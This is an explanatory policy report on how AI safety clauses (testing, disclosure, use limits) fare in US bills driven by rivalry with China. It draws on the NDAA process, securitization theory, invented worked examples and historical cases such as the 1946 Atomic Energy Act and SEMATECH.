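# What happens to AI safety provisions in laws passed to compete with a foreign rival

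## What is rival-threat consensus, and how does a safety provision travel through Congress?

The United States Congress has written much of its law on artificial intelligence (AI) and computer chips with China in mind. Supporters argue that without these laws, a foreign competitor will gain a dangerous lead. That argument is rival-threat framing. Rival-threat consensus exists when members of both parties agree to pass a law mainly because of this argument. For example, in its summary of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, the Senate Armed Services Committee described a "broad consensus" in Congress, the White House and the Pentagon about the threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Scholars of international relations call the wider process securitization, in which people come to accept an issue as a threat that justifies measures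 outside ordinary politics.

Some of these laws also contain clauses about the safety of AI itself, or did in an early draft. What happens to those clauses matters to anyone who wants Congress to require testing or disclosure, because bills devoted to AI safety seldom pass on their own. A campaigner can keep pushing for such a bill, or try to add a safety clause to a bill that is already advancing because of China. The second approach is worth its drawbacks only if the clause still has some effect by the time the bill becomes law.

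China bills, like safety bills, rarely become law by themselves, although members introduce many of them. In the Congress that opened in January 2025, the Washington think tank ICAS counted 564 bills and resolutions that mentioned China by August 8, 2025, of which 247 had substantive content on it. The Asia Group's *The 119th Congress and China* (2025), a consultancy's review, found that Congress debated over 800 China-related measures in 2024, and judged that substantive changes to the law had largely failed to reach the president. The notable exception was the act forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok. Carnegie Endowment (2023) had been more positive, crediting members with passing a variety of measures for a long competition. The two assessments may differ partly because of what they count as passing. During the House's "China Week" in September 2024, for example, members approved a bill on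 insecure routers by voice vote, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US House of Representatives Holds China Week* (2024), but approval by one chamber does not make a bill law.

Support from both parties seems necessary for a China bill to become law, but it doesn't guarantee passage. CSIS's *All Bark and No Bite*, a think tank's count of China bills in the 2023–24 Congress, found that 249 of 576 had sponsors from both parties, and that every one that became law had support from both. A China measure also needs a larger bill to carry it. According to ICAS's *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, many standalone China measures stalled early in 2025, while the fiscal 2026 NDAA enacted provisions on the main elements of the rivalry. So China measures probably have an advantage over safety measures more because they are easier to attach to a bill that will pass than because they can pass alone.

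### Three kinds of safety provision

A safety provision is a clause meant to reduce harm from AI itself. Evaluation clauses require someone to test a model, for example to see whether it can help a novice make a weapon. Transparency clauses require a developer or an agency to publish something or report it to officials. Limits on use forbid an application or set conditions on it, such as a person's approval before a weapon fires. A restriction on chip exports, the subject of three bills in 2026, is not a safety provision under this definition because its purpose is to slow a rival. A chip bill can still contain a safety provision.

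A single sentence of a bill can combine these. It may require a test and publication of the results, and negotiators can keep the test while deleting the requirement to publish.

### From draft to agency

A member introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. A bill that imposes duties on AI companies usually goes to a commerce or science committee. Most bills get no further. The introduced text is the baseline for measuring every later version.

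Committees revise bills at a meeting called a markup, but much of the revising happens beforehand. Thornberry (2021), the Texas Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee from 2015 to 2019, describes the process for the defense bill in *The National Defense Authorization Act*. Members file some 300 to 400 amendments. Leaders and staff rework the wording with the sponsors, and the committee accepts the vast majority with little debate. Members argue over perhaps 40 or 50, and settle about half of those by voice vote, which doesn't record how each member voted.

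The Senate's process is harder to follow. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process explains that the Senate Armed Services Committee generally holds its full markups in closed session. The committee also typically reports an original bill, one that has not been formally introduced before, so outsiders trying to find out what the committee changed may have no earlier version to compare.

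The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer on the floor. Members filed 752 amendments to the fiscal 2021 NDAA, by Thornberry's count, and the committee allowed 407, so the other 345 never came before the House. The House approves many of the allowed amendments en bloc, in packages with minimal debate, and generally takes between ten and twenty recorded votes on NDAA amendments. If it took that many for fiscal 2021, about 95 percent of the amendments that reached the floor passed or failed without a recorded vote of their own.

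Both chambers must then pass the same text. Staff from the two armed services committees compare the bills, settle the minor differences and refer the substantive ones to members. In a bill that runs to hundreds of pages, an AI testing requirement may well count as minor. The compromise goes back to each chamber as a conference report, which neither can amend, so a member who objects to a deletion can only vote against the entire bill. Negotiators drop major provisions too. Thornberry recalls that they removed a repeal of the 2002 authorization for war in Iraq, which the House had voted to include in its fiscal 2020 bill.

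A second Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025), on how to navigate the bill, points readers to the explanatory statement that accompanies the compromise, which lists "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted". The list includes clauses that negotiators dropped, but not those in which they changed "shall" to "may". Finding those changes requires comparing the texts line by line.

According to the same primer, the report each committee writes to go with its bill can direct an official to do something by a certain date. Agencies generally treat such a direction as an instruction, but it has no legal force, and the chambers do not debate or amend the report on the floor. Staff who move a testing duty from the bill to the report therefore weaken it without deleting it.

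The president signs or vetoes the whole bill. Thornberry counted five vetoes of the NDAA in fifty-nine years. A sixth, of the fiscal 2021 bill, came later, and Congress overrode it. Veto threats are far more common. The White House sends Congress its objections while the bills are on the floor, and negotiators have to judge which objections would lead to a veto. Its objections to the House's fiscal 2021 version ran to thirteen pages and covered nearly sixty issues. An administration that dislikes a safety clause can therefore get it trimmed without a veto.

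The NDAA permits programs and sets spending ceilings, but a separate appropriation provides the money, so a provision can be signed into law without being funded. The two usually match on big items. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its spending bill, funds a 3.6 percent military pay raise "consistent with" the Senate's NDAA. A small testing program has no such assurance. In some years Congress passes no new appropriations act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the military spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution, a stopgap that broadly extends the previous year's funding and usually leaves no room for new programs. A civilian agency faces a further difficulty because its money comes from a different spending bill, written by people who had no part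 in writing the NDAA.

Finally, the agency has to write the guidance, hire the testers and send the report, and it can be late. Congress can discourage delay by withholding money. The fiscal 2026 NDAA withholds a fifth of two Pentagon under secretaries' travel money until the department sets up an office for explosives and propellants. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found similar travel restrictions throughout the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 bill. A safety provision with a deadline but no such penalty depends much more on the agency's goodwill.

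### Why the defense bill carries other people's measures

A rider is a measure attached to a bill about something else. Legislators attach riders to the NDAA because it reliably passes. Congress has passed one for 65 fiscal years in a row, through fiscal 2026. CSET's *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker*, from a Georgetown University research center, lists the NDAA among the few "must-pass" bills each year. Thornberry links the rise in floor amendments filed, from 355 for fiscal 2016 to 752 for fiscal 2021, to the shrinking number of other chances to legislate. Past riders include paid parental leave for federal employees. The fiscal 2026 bill included both survivor benefits for firefighters who die of job-related cancers and a defense technology partnership with Taiwan, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025).

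However, Congress passes "must-pass" bills by habit, and that habit has been strained in 2026. The parties can agree about the rival and still fight over the defense bill. *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (The Star, 2026) reports that countering Beijing was prominent in both chambers' proposals. Yet Senate Democrats blocked the bill on July 14 over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reports that the House passed its version that month by only 216 to 212, largely on party lines.

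In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the House-passed bill with a text from the Senate committee, not from the full Senate. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the NDAA could pass given "a legislative vehicle for it to ride on". *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes his plan to combine it with a stopgap funding bill due by December 11. The NDAA usually carries other measures as riders, but under this plan it would be the rider. Its final terms were still open on December 4. When a defense bill passes this way, most senators may get no chance to amend it on the floor before they vote on the negotiated text.

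A rider on civilian AI needs the consent of the armed services committees' leaders, who control the text, and of the committees responsible for commerce and consumer products, which are outside those leaders' jurisdiction. Because the armed services leaders control the text, lobbyists write to them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) went to just four people, the chair and the senior minority member of each armed services committee. In the House, a member who offers an amendment on another committee's subject must typically bring a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it. Without the letter, the bill could be referred to the other committee and delayed. The Congressional Research Service describes these letters as a House practice. The check is looser in the Senate, but floor amendments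 there usually depend on unanimous consent, so a single senator who objects on behalf of a commerce committee can hold one up. Members of other committees may also join the final negotiation on the parts that concern them.

This arrangement gives a drafter a reason to rewrite a civilian safety clause as a military one. If the clause binds only the Department of Defense, it falls within the armed services committees' own jurisdiction and needs no letter from another committee. Some of the shift of safety provisions toward the Department could therefore come from committee rules rather than fear of China, and evidence that clauses moved is not enough to distinguish the two causes.

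### Telling what happened to a clause

A safety provision can have four outcomes between its first draft and its application. It is kept if the duty it imposes survives in substance. It is weakened if the duty is reduced, or if it stays in law but Congress never funds it. It is moved to defense if responsibility passes from a civilian body to the defense establishment, and it is dropped if it disappears. A provision can be both weakened and moved.

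Six features of the text settle most cases:

- whether the duty is mandatory ("shall") or optional ("may")
- who is covered
- which agency acts
- who sees the results
- whether there is money
- whether the clause expires

An invented clause shows how they work. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, whose name until June 2025 was the AI Safety Institute. Suppose the bill as introduced reads:

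> The Director of CAISI shall test each frontier model before its developer releases it, and shall publish the results within 60 days. This section authorizes $40 million a year for that purpose.

The enacted version, eleven months later, reads:

> The Secretary of Defense may test any frontier model that the Department buys, and shall brief the armed services committees on the results of any test. This section expires on September 30, 2029.

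| Feature | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory? | Yes | Testing optional; briefing required if a test takes place |
| Who is covered? | Every developer of a frontier model | Only suppliers to the Department |
| Which agency acts? | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Department of Defense |
| Who sees the results? | The public | Two committees |
| Is there money? | $40 million a year authorized, not yet appropriated | None specified |
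| Does it expire? | No | Yes, in 2029 |

Congress has moved the testing duty to defense, weakened it, and dropped the duty to publish. A sponsor could announce under either version that the law provides for testing frontier models, so counting provisions by title overstates what survives. None of the changes required a recorded vote. Staff could have made them all while reconciling the two chambers' bills, and a commerce committee that disliked the original could have insisted on them in exchange for its letter.

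The six features can't be added up into a single score. The enacted version has one practical advantage, which is that the Pentagon, as a customer, can refuse to buy a model it has not tested. The introduced version gives CAISI no way to make a reluctant developer hand over its model. The Pentagon might also be able to fund more testing from money it already has than a $40 million authorization would if Congress never appropriated the money. But the enacted clause covers only models that the military buys, so it does not apply to a developer that sells only to the public.

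## What does securitization theory predict, and how could the prediction fail?

Comparing two versions of a clause shows what Congress changed, but not why. A testing duty could have ended up with the Pentagon because of fear of China, or because a drafter wanted to avoid asking another committee for a letter. Securitization theory gives a reason to suspect that fear was the cause, and suggests which clauses should be weakened most. But the theory grew out of debates about European security and contains no ready-made predictions about amendments, so anyone testing it on Congress has to derive them first.

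### How an issue becomes a security issue

Wæver (1995) argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* that "security" is a speech act, a statement that performs an action, as a promise or a bet does. By calling something a security problem, an official claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it. The analysis depends on whether people in power have treated the issue as a matter of survival that takes priority over everything else, not on whether the danger is real.

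Wæver developed the idea with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main text of what scholars call the Copenhagen School. In their definition, quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*, a speaker wins support for "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind" by presenting something as an existential threat. The thing said to need protection is the referent object, and the people the speaker must persuade are the audience. Suppose a committee chair tells colleagues that China will overtake the United States unless the Pentagon can seize a chip factory. The chair is the speaker, the United States is the referent object, the colleagues are the audience and the seizure is the emergency measure.

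Desecuritization returns an issue to ordinary bargaining. Wæver's main example is détente, when Western governments tried to persuade the communist regimes of Eastern Europe to stop treating contact with the West as a threat to their survival. He suspected that taking issues off the security agenda would often work better than adding new ones. For AI, desecuritization might mean treating a model test like a drug trial, with benefits and drawbacks that legislators can negotiate over.

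The theory is less clear about what makes a security claim succeed. In the 1995 essay, Wæver argued that an issue becomes a security problem once elites declare it one, although he allowed that the declaration can fail. He thought it had failed in Eastern Europe in 1989, when no leader was willing to call for order. In his 2005 article *The Three Faces of Securitization*, Thierry Balzacq put much more weight on the audience and the context. He argued that a claim works when it fits what listeners already feel and the circumstances they are in. He also distinguished moral support, which can come from the wider public, from the formal support of a body that can authorize the measure, such as a parliament. Balzacq's version is easier to test on Congress, because cosponsors, votes and changes to a bill's text are evidence of whether Congress gave formal support.

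A study of speeches could miss a lot. In *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, McDonald objected that securitization theory focuses on what dominant actors say, when they intervene, and how they name threats. Vuori defends the speech-act reading and thinks it can take context seriously. But McDonald's objection seems hard to avoid for legislation, because staff rework much of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) before anyone makes a speech about it.

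"Threat" may also be the wrong category for AI safety. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguished threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. A hostile army is a threat, while a town built on a flood plain is at risk. Governments defend against threats but manage risks through long-term precaution, and Corry calls turning an issue into a matter of precaution "riskification". Most safety provisions look like precaution, such as a duty to test a model before release, which makes an accident less likely rather than defending against an enemy. Rival-threat framing may therefore suit such a clause badly even when everyone involved wants it to pass.

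### Protecting a country or protecting everyone

The referent object, the thing said to need protection, can be larger than a country. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, class this as macrosecuritization, in which the speaker presents a danger to a group larger than any state, here all of humanity. They contrast it with Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which the "free world" needs protection from rivals such as China. Both texts raise alarm about very powerful AI, but they point toward different laws.

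The late Canadian scholar Nathan Sears studied what happens when the two kinds of argument compete. Sears (2023), in the dissertation *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against dangers to everyone. No world authority can act for humanity, so the result depends on whether the great powers agree. If their leaders fear the common danger most, agreement is possible. If they fear each other more, they put national power first and the attempt fails. Sears named three conditions that influence which fear wins:

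- how stable the international distribution of power is
- how much influence the domestic advocates on each side have over the government, and what their interests are
- what political leaders believe about the threats

His cases were the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014.

Rivalry can also intensify itself. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the security dilemma, in which one state arms for defense, others can't tell that the purpose is defensive, and their precautions leave everyone less secure. Washington could regard an AI program as protection while Beijing sees it as a bid for dominance.

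Three cases, one of them unfinished, can't establish how often rivalry defeats a common effort, and there are other accounts of the same history. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears, offers one for the atomic bomb. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed when the bomb was invented about whether it endangered humanity at all. Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely recognized, institutions had formed around the weapons and made them hard to remove. Doubt about the danger might therefore have prevented international control even if the rivalry had been milder. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov 2024) also criticizes scholars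 for neglecting failed attempts and explaining them ad hoc. It is also not obvious that humanity is a safe referent object. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry 2023), a reply to Sears's earlier work, asks whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalize power.

National fear sometimes also produces a common benefit. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states dismantled biological weapons programs for national security reasons before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. In a possible AI parallel they give, Washington could make AI companies protect their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that China can't copy them. The same protections would keep the weights away from terrorists. So Sears's argument leaves room for a safety clause to do well in a China bill if it protects against both the rival and the technology.

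### What studies of AI policy have found

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also made one of the more detailed attempts to apply the theory to American AI policy. They collected 25 texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press, and marked passages with 30 codes such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. Some government texts named an adversary and urged quick action, in line with threat-based securitization. Others discussed prevention and oversight, which fits Corry's account of risk, and two texts did neither.

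Their clearest contrast is between President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president. That report mentions China 696 times.

| Code, as a share of all codes in the document | 2023 executive order | Commission report |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |

The difference is large, but it might exist only because a national security commission writes about national security. In a third document, a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, "militarization" made up 43.7 percent of the codes, about four times the commission's share. The Service writes neutral background for legislators, so a high score seems to reflect a document's subject at least as much as any call for exceptional measures.

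Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also considered whether the party in power explains the difference, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and more of the risk-based ones date from Biden's. They judged the evidence inconclusive. Trump's 2020 order on AI in federal agencies also leaned toward risk language.

The pattern also appears in China. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argued that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. In that case, officials use security language to speed up a technology. But *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, which analyzed 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025, found three main patterns of discussion, one of which treats AI as an opportunity for human development and economic growth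 rather than as a threat.

These studies show that officials talk about AI in the way the theory describes. But they don't follow a clause from a draft into law, so they can't show whether the language changed what Congress enacted.

### Four predictions for Congress

Wæver's discussion of the environment is the most useful part for making predictions. By the early 1990s, some politicians and activists had begun to call pollution a security threat. Wæver collected several warnings about this, including Daniel Deudney's that it would encourage "us versus them" thinking. People who look for threats abroad tend to overlook their own country's contribution to the problem. The security label also favors centralized state responses and lets officials claim the right to act without the usual constraints.

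Each of these warnings has a counterpart in AI legislation. The country's "own contribution" would be the models that American companies build. For bills that rest on rival-threat framing, the theory then implies four things:

1. Clauses that protect the nation from a rival, such as security rules for model weights, survive.
2. Clauses that protect the public from domestic developers, such as independent audits, come out weaker.
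3. Secrecy grows, so that a duty to publish becomes a duty to brief officials.
4. Defense and intelligence agencies gain tasks that a draft gave to civilian ones.

Testing the second prediction requires measuring the difference in survival rates between rival-focused and developer-focused clauses, both in China bills and in bills that don't involve a rival. If the difference is about the same in both groups, the prediction fails. Finding that Congress weakens audits in China bills isn't enough to support the prediction, because Congress may weaken them in other bills too.

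The secrecy prediction likewise needs a baseline. Even without competition from China, testers would have good reason to withhold details of how a model helped someone design a pathogen. Duties to publish harmless information, such as how many models an office tested in a year, are a better test. For the prediction about agencies, a new Pentagon task counts as evidence only if the draft gave that task to another agency. Congress often gives the Pentagon new work in defense bills, and most of it isn't taken from anyone else.

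A determined supporter of the theory could explain away any result. If Congress keeps a strong testing duty in a China bill, the supporter can say that members saw AI as a risk, not a threat, and that Corry predicted this. Stritzel (2007) complained of contradictory applications of the theory and quoted Wæver's admission that empirical studies don't follow a standard format. To guard against after-the-fact explanations, researchers should classify each bill's framing from its introduced text and the sponsor's first statement before looking at what happened to the clause. Ideally, the people classifying the framing wouldn't know the outcome.

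### Is an ordinary law an exceptional measure?

Taken literally, the Copenhagen School's definition of securitization excludes most of what Congress does about China. A statute goes through the normal process of committees, votes and a signature. If securitization requires breaking the rules that normally bind, then a consensus that a rival is a threat isn't securitization when it produces only statutes, and the theory predicts little about it.

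The defense bill goes through closed markups, and nobody can amend its final text. Congress used the same procedure for firefighters' survivor benefits, so even if the procedure is exceptional, it can't be evidence that fear of China suspended the rules.

Looking at what a law permits makes more sense, because Congress can use its ordinary procedures to pass a law that lets an agency hide its findings, skip public comment or avoid court review. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw a similar line. They regard the requirement in Biden's 2023 order that developers of the largest models report on their training and test results as normal politics, since drug makers and airlines face comparable duties. They think a system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every model above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. A congressional advisory commission's 2024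 proposal for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, to reach artificial general intelligence sooner, also seems to belong at the exceptional end.

Testing and disclosure, the safety provisions that campaigners most often seek, are the ones that least need a threat to justify them. Climate policy suggests that even very alarming language may end in ordinary administration. Methmann and Rothe (2012), in *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, found that apocalyptic images in global climate debates rarely led to exceptional measures and more often supported risk management.

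A weaker version of the theory, in which framing a rival as a threat changes priorities and the choice of agency within ordinary law, probably suits Congress better. Some later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, already study security as routine work by agencies. All four predictions still follow from this version. But it is much less distinctive, because lobbyists and committee chairs also change priorities within ordinary law, so it has to explain the record better than their influence does.

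### Four other explanations

Committee jurisdiction is the simplest alternative explanation. It explains quite well why duties move to defense agencies in the NDAA, since the move avoids a jurisdictional letter from another committee. It doesn't explain the same move in a bill that a commerce or science committee wrote, because leaving the duty with a civilian agency would be easier there.

If industry lobbying explains which provisions Congress weakens, the choice should depend on what they cost companies. An audit that delays a product launch should attract more opposition than a report that a government office writes about itself. But a company that dislikes an audit can also argue that it would slow American firms down against China. If Congress then deletes the audit, both lobbying and securitization theory can explain the deletion. Duties that cost companies nothing better distinguish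 the two explanations, because lobbyists have little reason to attack them.

The political scientist John Kingdon offered another account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop separately, and that a law becomes possible when they briefly come together, in what he called a policy window. Advocates who have a text ready can use the window before it closes. On this account, a Chinese breakthrough matters because it opens a window, as an accident at home might. Whether a safety clause survives would then depend on timing and preparation, and rivalry with China would not be especially likely to push it out.

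Finally, riders may be weak in general. Their sponsors usually sit outside the final negotiation, and the negotiators care more about ships and pay. If that is the explanation, safety clauses do badly for the same reasons as riders on fisheries or housing. Testing this means comparing safety clauses with riders that have nothing to do with AI, which people who study AI policy could easily forget to read.

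| Explanation | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Securitization | Developer-focused clauses do worse than rival-focused ones, especially in China bills | The gap is just as wide in bills with no rival in view |
| Committee jurisdiction | Duties go to agencies that the bill's own committee oversees | Duties move to defense in bills from a commerce committee |
| Industry lobbying | Congress weakens duties roughly in line with their cost to companies | Congress weakens costless duties just as often |
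| Policy windows | Survival depends on timing and on having a text ready | The same text does equally well at quiet times |
| Weakness of riders | Safety riders do about as badly as other riders | Safety riders do much worse than comparable riders |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and probably are in a typical NDAA negotiation. A few cases would distinguish them better than a large count. Suppose a commerce committee's China bill requires CAISI to publish its own testing methods. The requirement puts almost no burden on developers, and the committee already oversees the agency. If negotiators delete the requirement there but keep the same sentence in a consumer safety bill, jurisdiction and lobbying are poor explanations and securitization is a fairly good one. If they keep it in both bills, the secrecy prediction has failed in a case where it should have held.

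The order of events can also help. If members narrow a clause the week after an industry letter and nobody mentions China until later, the rival threat looks like a justification for a decision they had already made. But the decisive exchanges often take place among staff and leave no public record. An interview years later may be the only evidence, and people tend to remember their motives as better than they were.

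### Why a simple count can mislead

A simpler test would be to count how many safety clauses survive with and without rival-threat framing. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Legislators introduce 100 safety clauses, 60 with rival-threat framing and 40 without. A clause "passes" if some version of it becomes law, and it stays "intact" if the duty it imposes survives in substance.

| Invented figures | Rival-framed | Other |
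|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 60 | 40 |
| Passed in some form | 12 | 2 |
| Passed intact | 3 | 1 |
| Intact, as a share of those passed | 25% | 50% |
| Intact, as a share of those introduced | 5% | 2.5% |

Safety clauses with rival-threat framing are four times as likely to pass as those without it (20 percent against 5), but half as likely to stay intact once passed (25 percent against 50). Overall, they are twice as likely to become law intact (5 percent against 2.5). Both critics and supporters of the framing would have the arithmetic right if critics cited the second comparison to argue that it ruins safety clauses and supporters cited the third to argue that it doubles their chances.

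For a campaigner deciding how to present a new clause, the share of clauses introduced is the more relevant figure, because nobody knows in advance which will pass. But it doesn't capture the effects of the nine framed clauses that passed in a reduced form, which might still do some good or might let Congress regard the problem as solved.

The numbers are also tiny, with only two of the unframed clauses passing. If negotiators had weakened one more of these, the 50 percent would have fallen to zero. If they had instead passed one more unframed clause intact, the two groups would have tied at 5 percent of those introduced. Chance alone would often produce differences like these. If the framing made no difference and four of the 14 clauses that passed stayed intact at random, the chance that at least one of the four would be unframed is about 51 percent.

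More data would fix that problem, but the comparison could still mislead because sponsors choose which clauses to frame this way. They may invoke China mainly for modest clauses that would have passed anyway. To continue with invented numbers, suppose that 40 of the 60 framed clauses only ask an agency for a report, and 11 of those pass. The other 20 put duties on companies, and one passes. Suppose also that all 40 unframed clauses put duties on companies, and two pass. Clauses with duties on companies then pass 5 percent of the time with or without the framing, so the fourfold advantage comes entirely from the clauses that ask for reports.

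The bias could also make the framing look less effective than it is, if sponsors save the China argument for clauses that are in trouble. The few unframed clauses that pass may be ones that nobody opposed, so their high survival rate is weak evidence of how a contested clause would fare without the framing.

Researchers could compare the same text introduced twice, once with the China argument and once without, ideally by the same sponsor in the same Congress. They could also study a sudden Chinese advance that comes after members have introduced their clauses but before negotiators settle them, since no sponsor chose its timing. But such an advance would also open a policy window in Kingdon's sense, so an increase in the number of clauses passed wouldn't by itself distinguish the two explanations. Better evidence would be which clauses negotiators cut, and whether they cut the audits of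 American developers first.

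## What happened to safety rules in earlier technology laws driven by a foreign rival?

Congress passed laws on new technology under foreign pressure long before AI, and some of those laws are old enough to show what happened to their safety provisions. Three cases offer a rough test of the four predictions: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the 1987 law that funded the SEMATECH chip consortium, and the rules on dangerous pathogens that Congress built up between 1996 and 2002. Some match AI and China better than others. Fear of Soviet spies affected the atomic law, but the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. Japan, the rival behind SEMATECH, was a military ally. The pathogen rules were a response to terrorism, so they can show how a security threat affects safety rules, but not how competition with another country does.

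### Atomic energy: civilian control and secrecy

When the Second World War ended, the Army still ran the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb. The Army helped draft the May-Johnson bill, which would have set up a part-time commission that military officers could serve on. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress and eventually President Truman rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power, an objection atomic scientists pressed especially hard. The bill's opponents also got the hearings transferred to a new Senate special committee under Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who sympathized with them. Truman then quietly withdrew his support for May-Johnson and, some months later, endorsed McMahon's bill, according to an EBSCO reference article.

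McMahon originally wanted to exclude the military from the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board, according to the Nuclear Museum. The House went further and put a military representative on the commission. The senators refused, and the House backed down in conference, as Time reported. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that the conference removed most of the other substantive amendments. The law that Truman signed on August 1, 1946, gave control to five full-time civilians. The liaison committee could object to their decisions and have the dispute taken to the president, but could not veto them.

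Civilian control survived, slightly weakened. This counts against the prediction that defense agencies gain tasks, because the Army lost a task to civilians. Committee jurisdiction explains the episode better. McMahon's special committee produced a civilian agency, while the House version, which went through the Military Affairs Committee, included a military seat. The transfer also changed less than the argument over it might suggest, since the AEC spent most of its early effort making weapons.

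Openness did much worse. McMahon's draft had a section on the "dissemination" of information. In February 1946, while senators were revising it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets, and the section became one on the "control" of information. It created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on three subjects:

- making or using atomic weapons
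- producing fissionable material, the fuel for bombs and reactors
- using that material to generate power

Everything in the category was secret from the start unless the commission decided that publication would not harm national security. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official decides to classify them.

This is fairly good evidence for the prediction that secrecy grows, because the category covered power generation as well as bomb designs. Outsiders would need some of the information on power generation to judge whether a reactor was safe. The inclusion of bomb designs is weak evidence about the effect of rivalry, since any government would have kept them secret.

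The 1946 act did contain a safety provision in the modern sense. It authorized the commission to set whatever standards it thought necessary to protect health and reduce the danger from explosions and other hazards of nuclear material. The commission did not have to set any, and because the government had a monopoly on the material, the commission was largely regulating itself. U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) acknowledges in its opening findings that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, which partly excuses the provision's vagueness.

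### One agency to promote reactors and regulate them

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors if they obtained a license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Its supporters backed it partly to keep American industry ahead of Britain and the Soviet Union in civilian nuclear power. The AEC now had to both encourage the industry and protect the public from it.

These duties soon conflicted. In 1956 the commission's own safety advisers warned that they lacked the information to say whether a proposed reactor near Detroit could run there without endangering the public. The commission withheld their report and issued a construction permit anyway. Congress responded in 1957 with a law that required the advisers to review every application for a power reactor and the commission to publish their reports. The same law limited the industry's liability for accidents. The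 episode suggests that Congress can reverse secrecy once a case embarrasses an agency, even during the Cold War.

The AEC kept both jobs until the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished it. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while a separate agency took over research, promotion and weapons. By then, critics, including some of the AEC's own scientists, had questioned for years whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. The energy crisis of 1973 also contributed, because the White House wanted an agency that could concentrate on new energy supplies. Pressure from abroad therefore probably helped bring about a separation that safety campaigners also wanted.

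The duty to protect the public stayed in the statute throughout those twenty years, so someone comparing legal texts would classify it as kept. It was weak because the law assigned it to an agency whose success depended on building reactors.

### SEMATECH and the campaign for a less toxic chip

In 1987 and 1988, 14 American chipmakers formed a research consortium called SEMATECH with government support (Flamm and Wang, *SEMATECH Revisited*, 2003). Japanese companies had been taking a growing share of the world chip market. Congress funded the consortium through a defense authorization act signed in December 1987. The act reserved $100 million of the Pentagon's research money for grants to SEMATECH in fiscal 1988 (U.S. Code, 2015). Federal funding eventually reached about $850 million, according to the National Academies.

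Chipmaking used solvents and gases that could seriously harm workers and neighbors. In January 1992, with SEMATECH's funding due for renewal, a coalition of community, labor and environmental groups called the Campaign for Responsible Technology asked Congress to make the environment an explicit goal and budget item for the consortium. The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip* reports that SEMATECH did not reply when the campaign asked which dangerous substances it used and how it planned to eliminate them. SEMATECH broke off the dialogue after criticism in the press. Two months later it declared itself open to "constructive dialogue", but it still did not supply a list of the substances.

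The campaign's coordinator, Rand Wilson, appealed to foreign competition by arguing that a nontoxic chip would make the United States competitive. One member company had announced that it was leaving the consortium, and two more were rumored to be leaving, so SEMATECH might have needed allies in Congress, which gave the campaign some leverage. But the campaigners conceded that they had little political influence on the issue, and they planned to brief the House science committee even though the money came through the defense budget.

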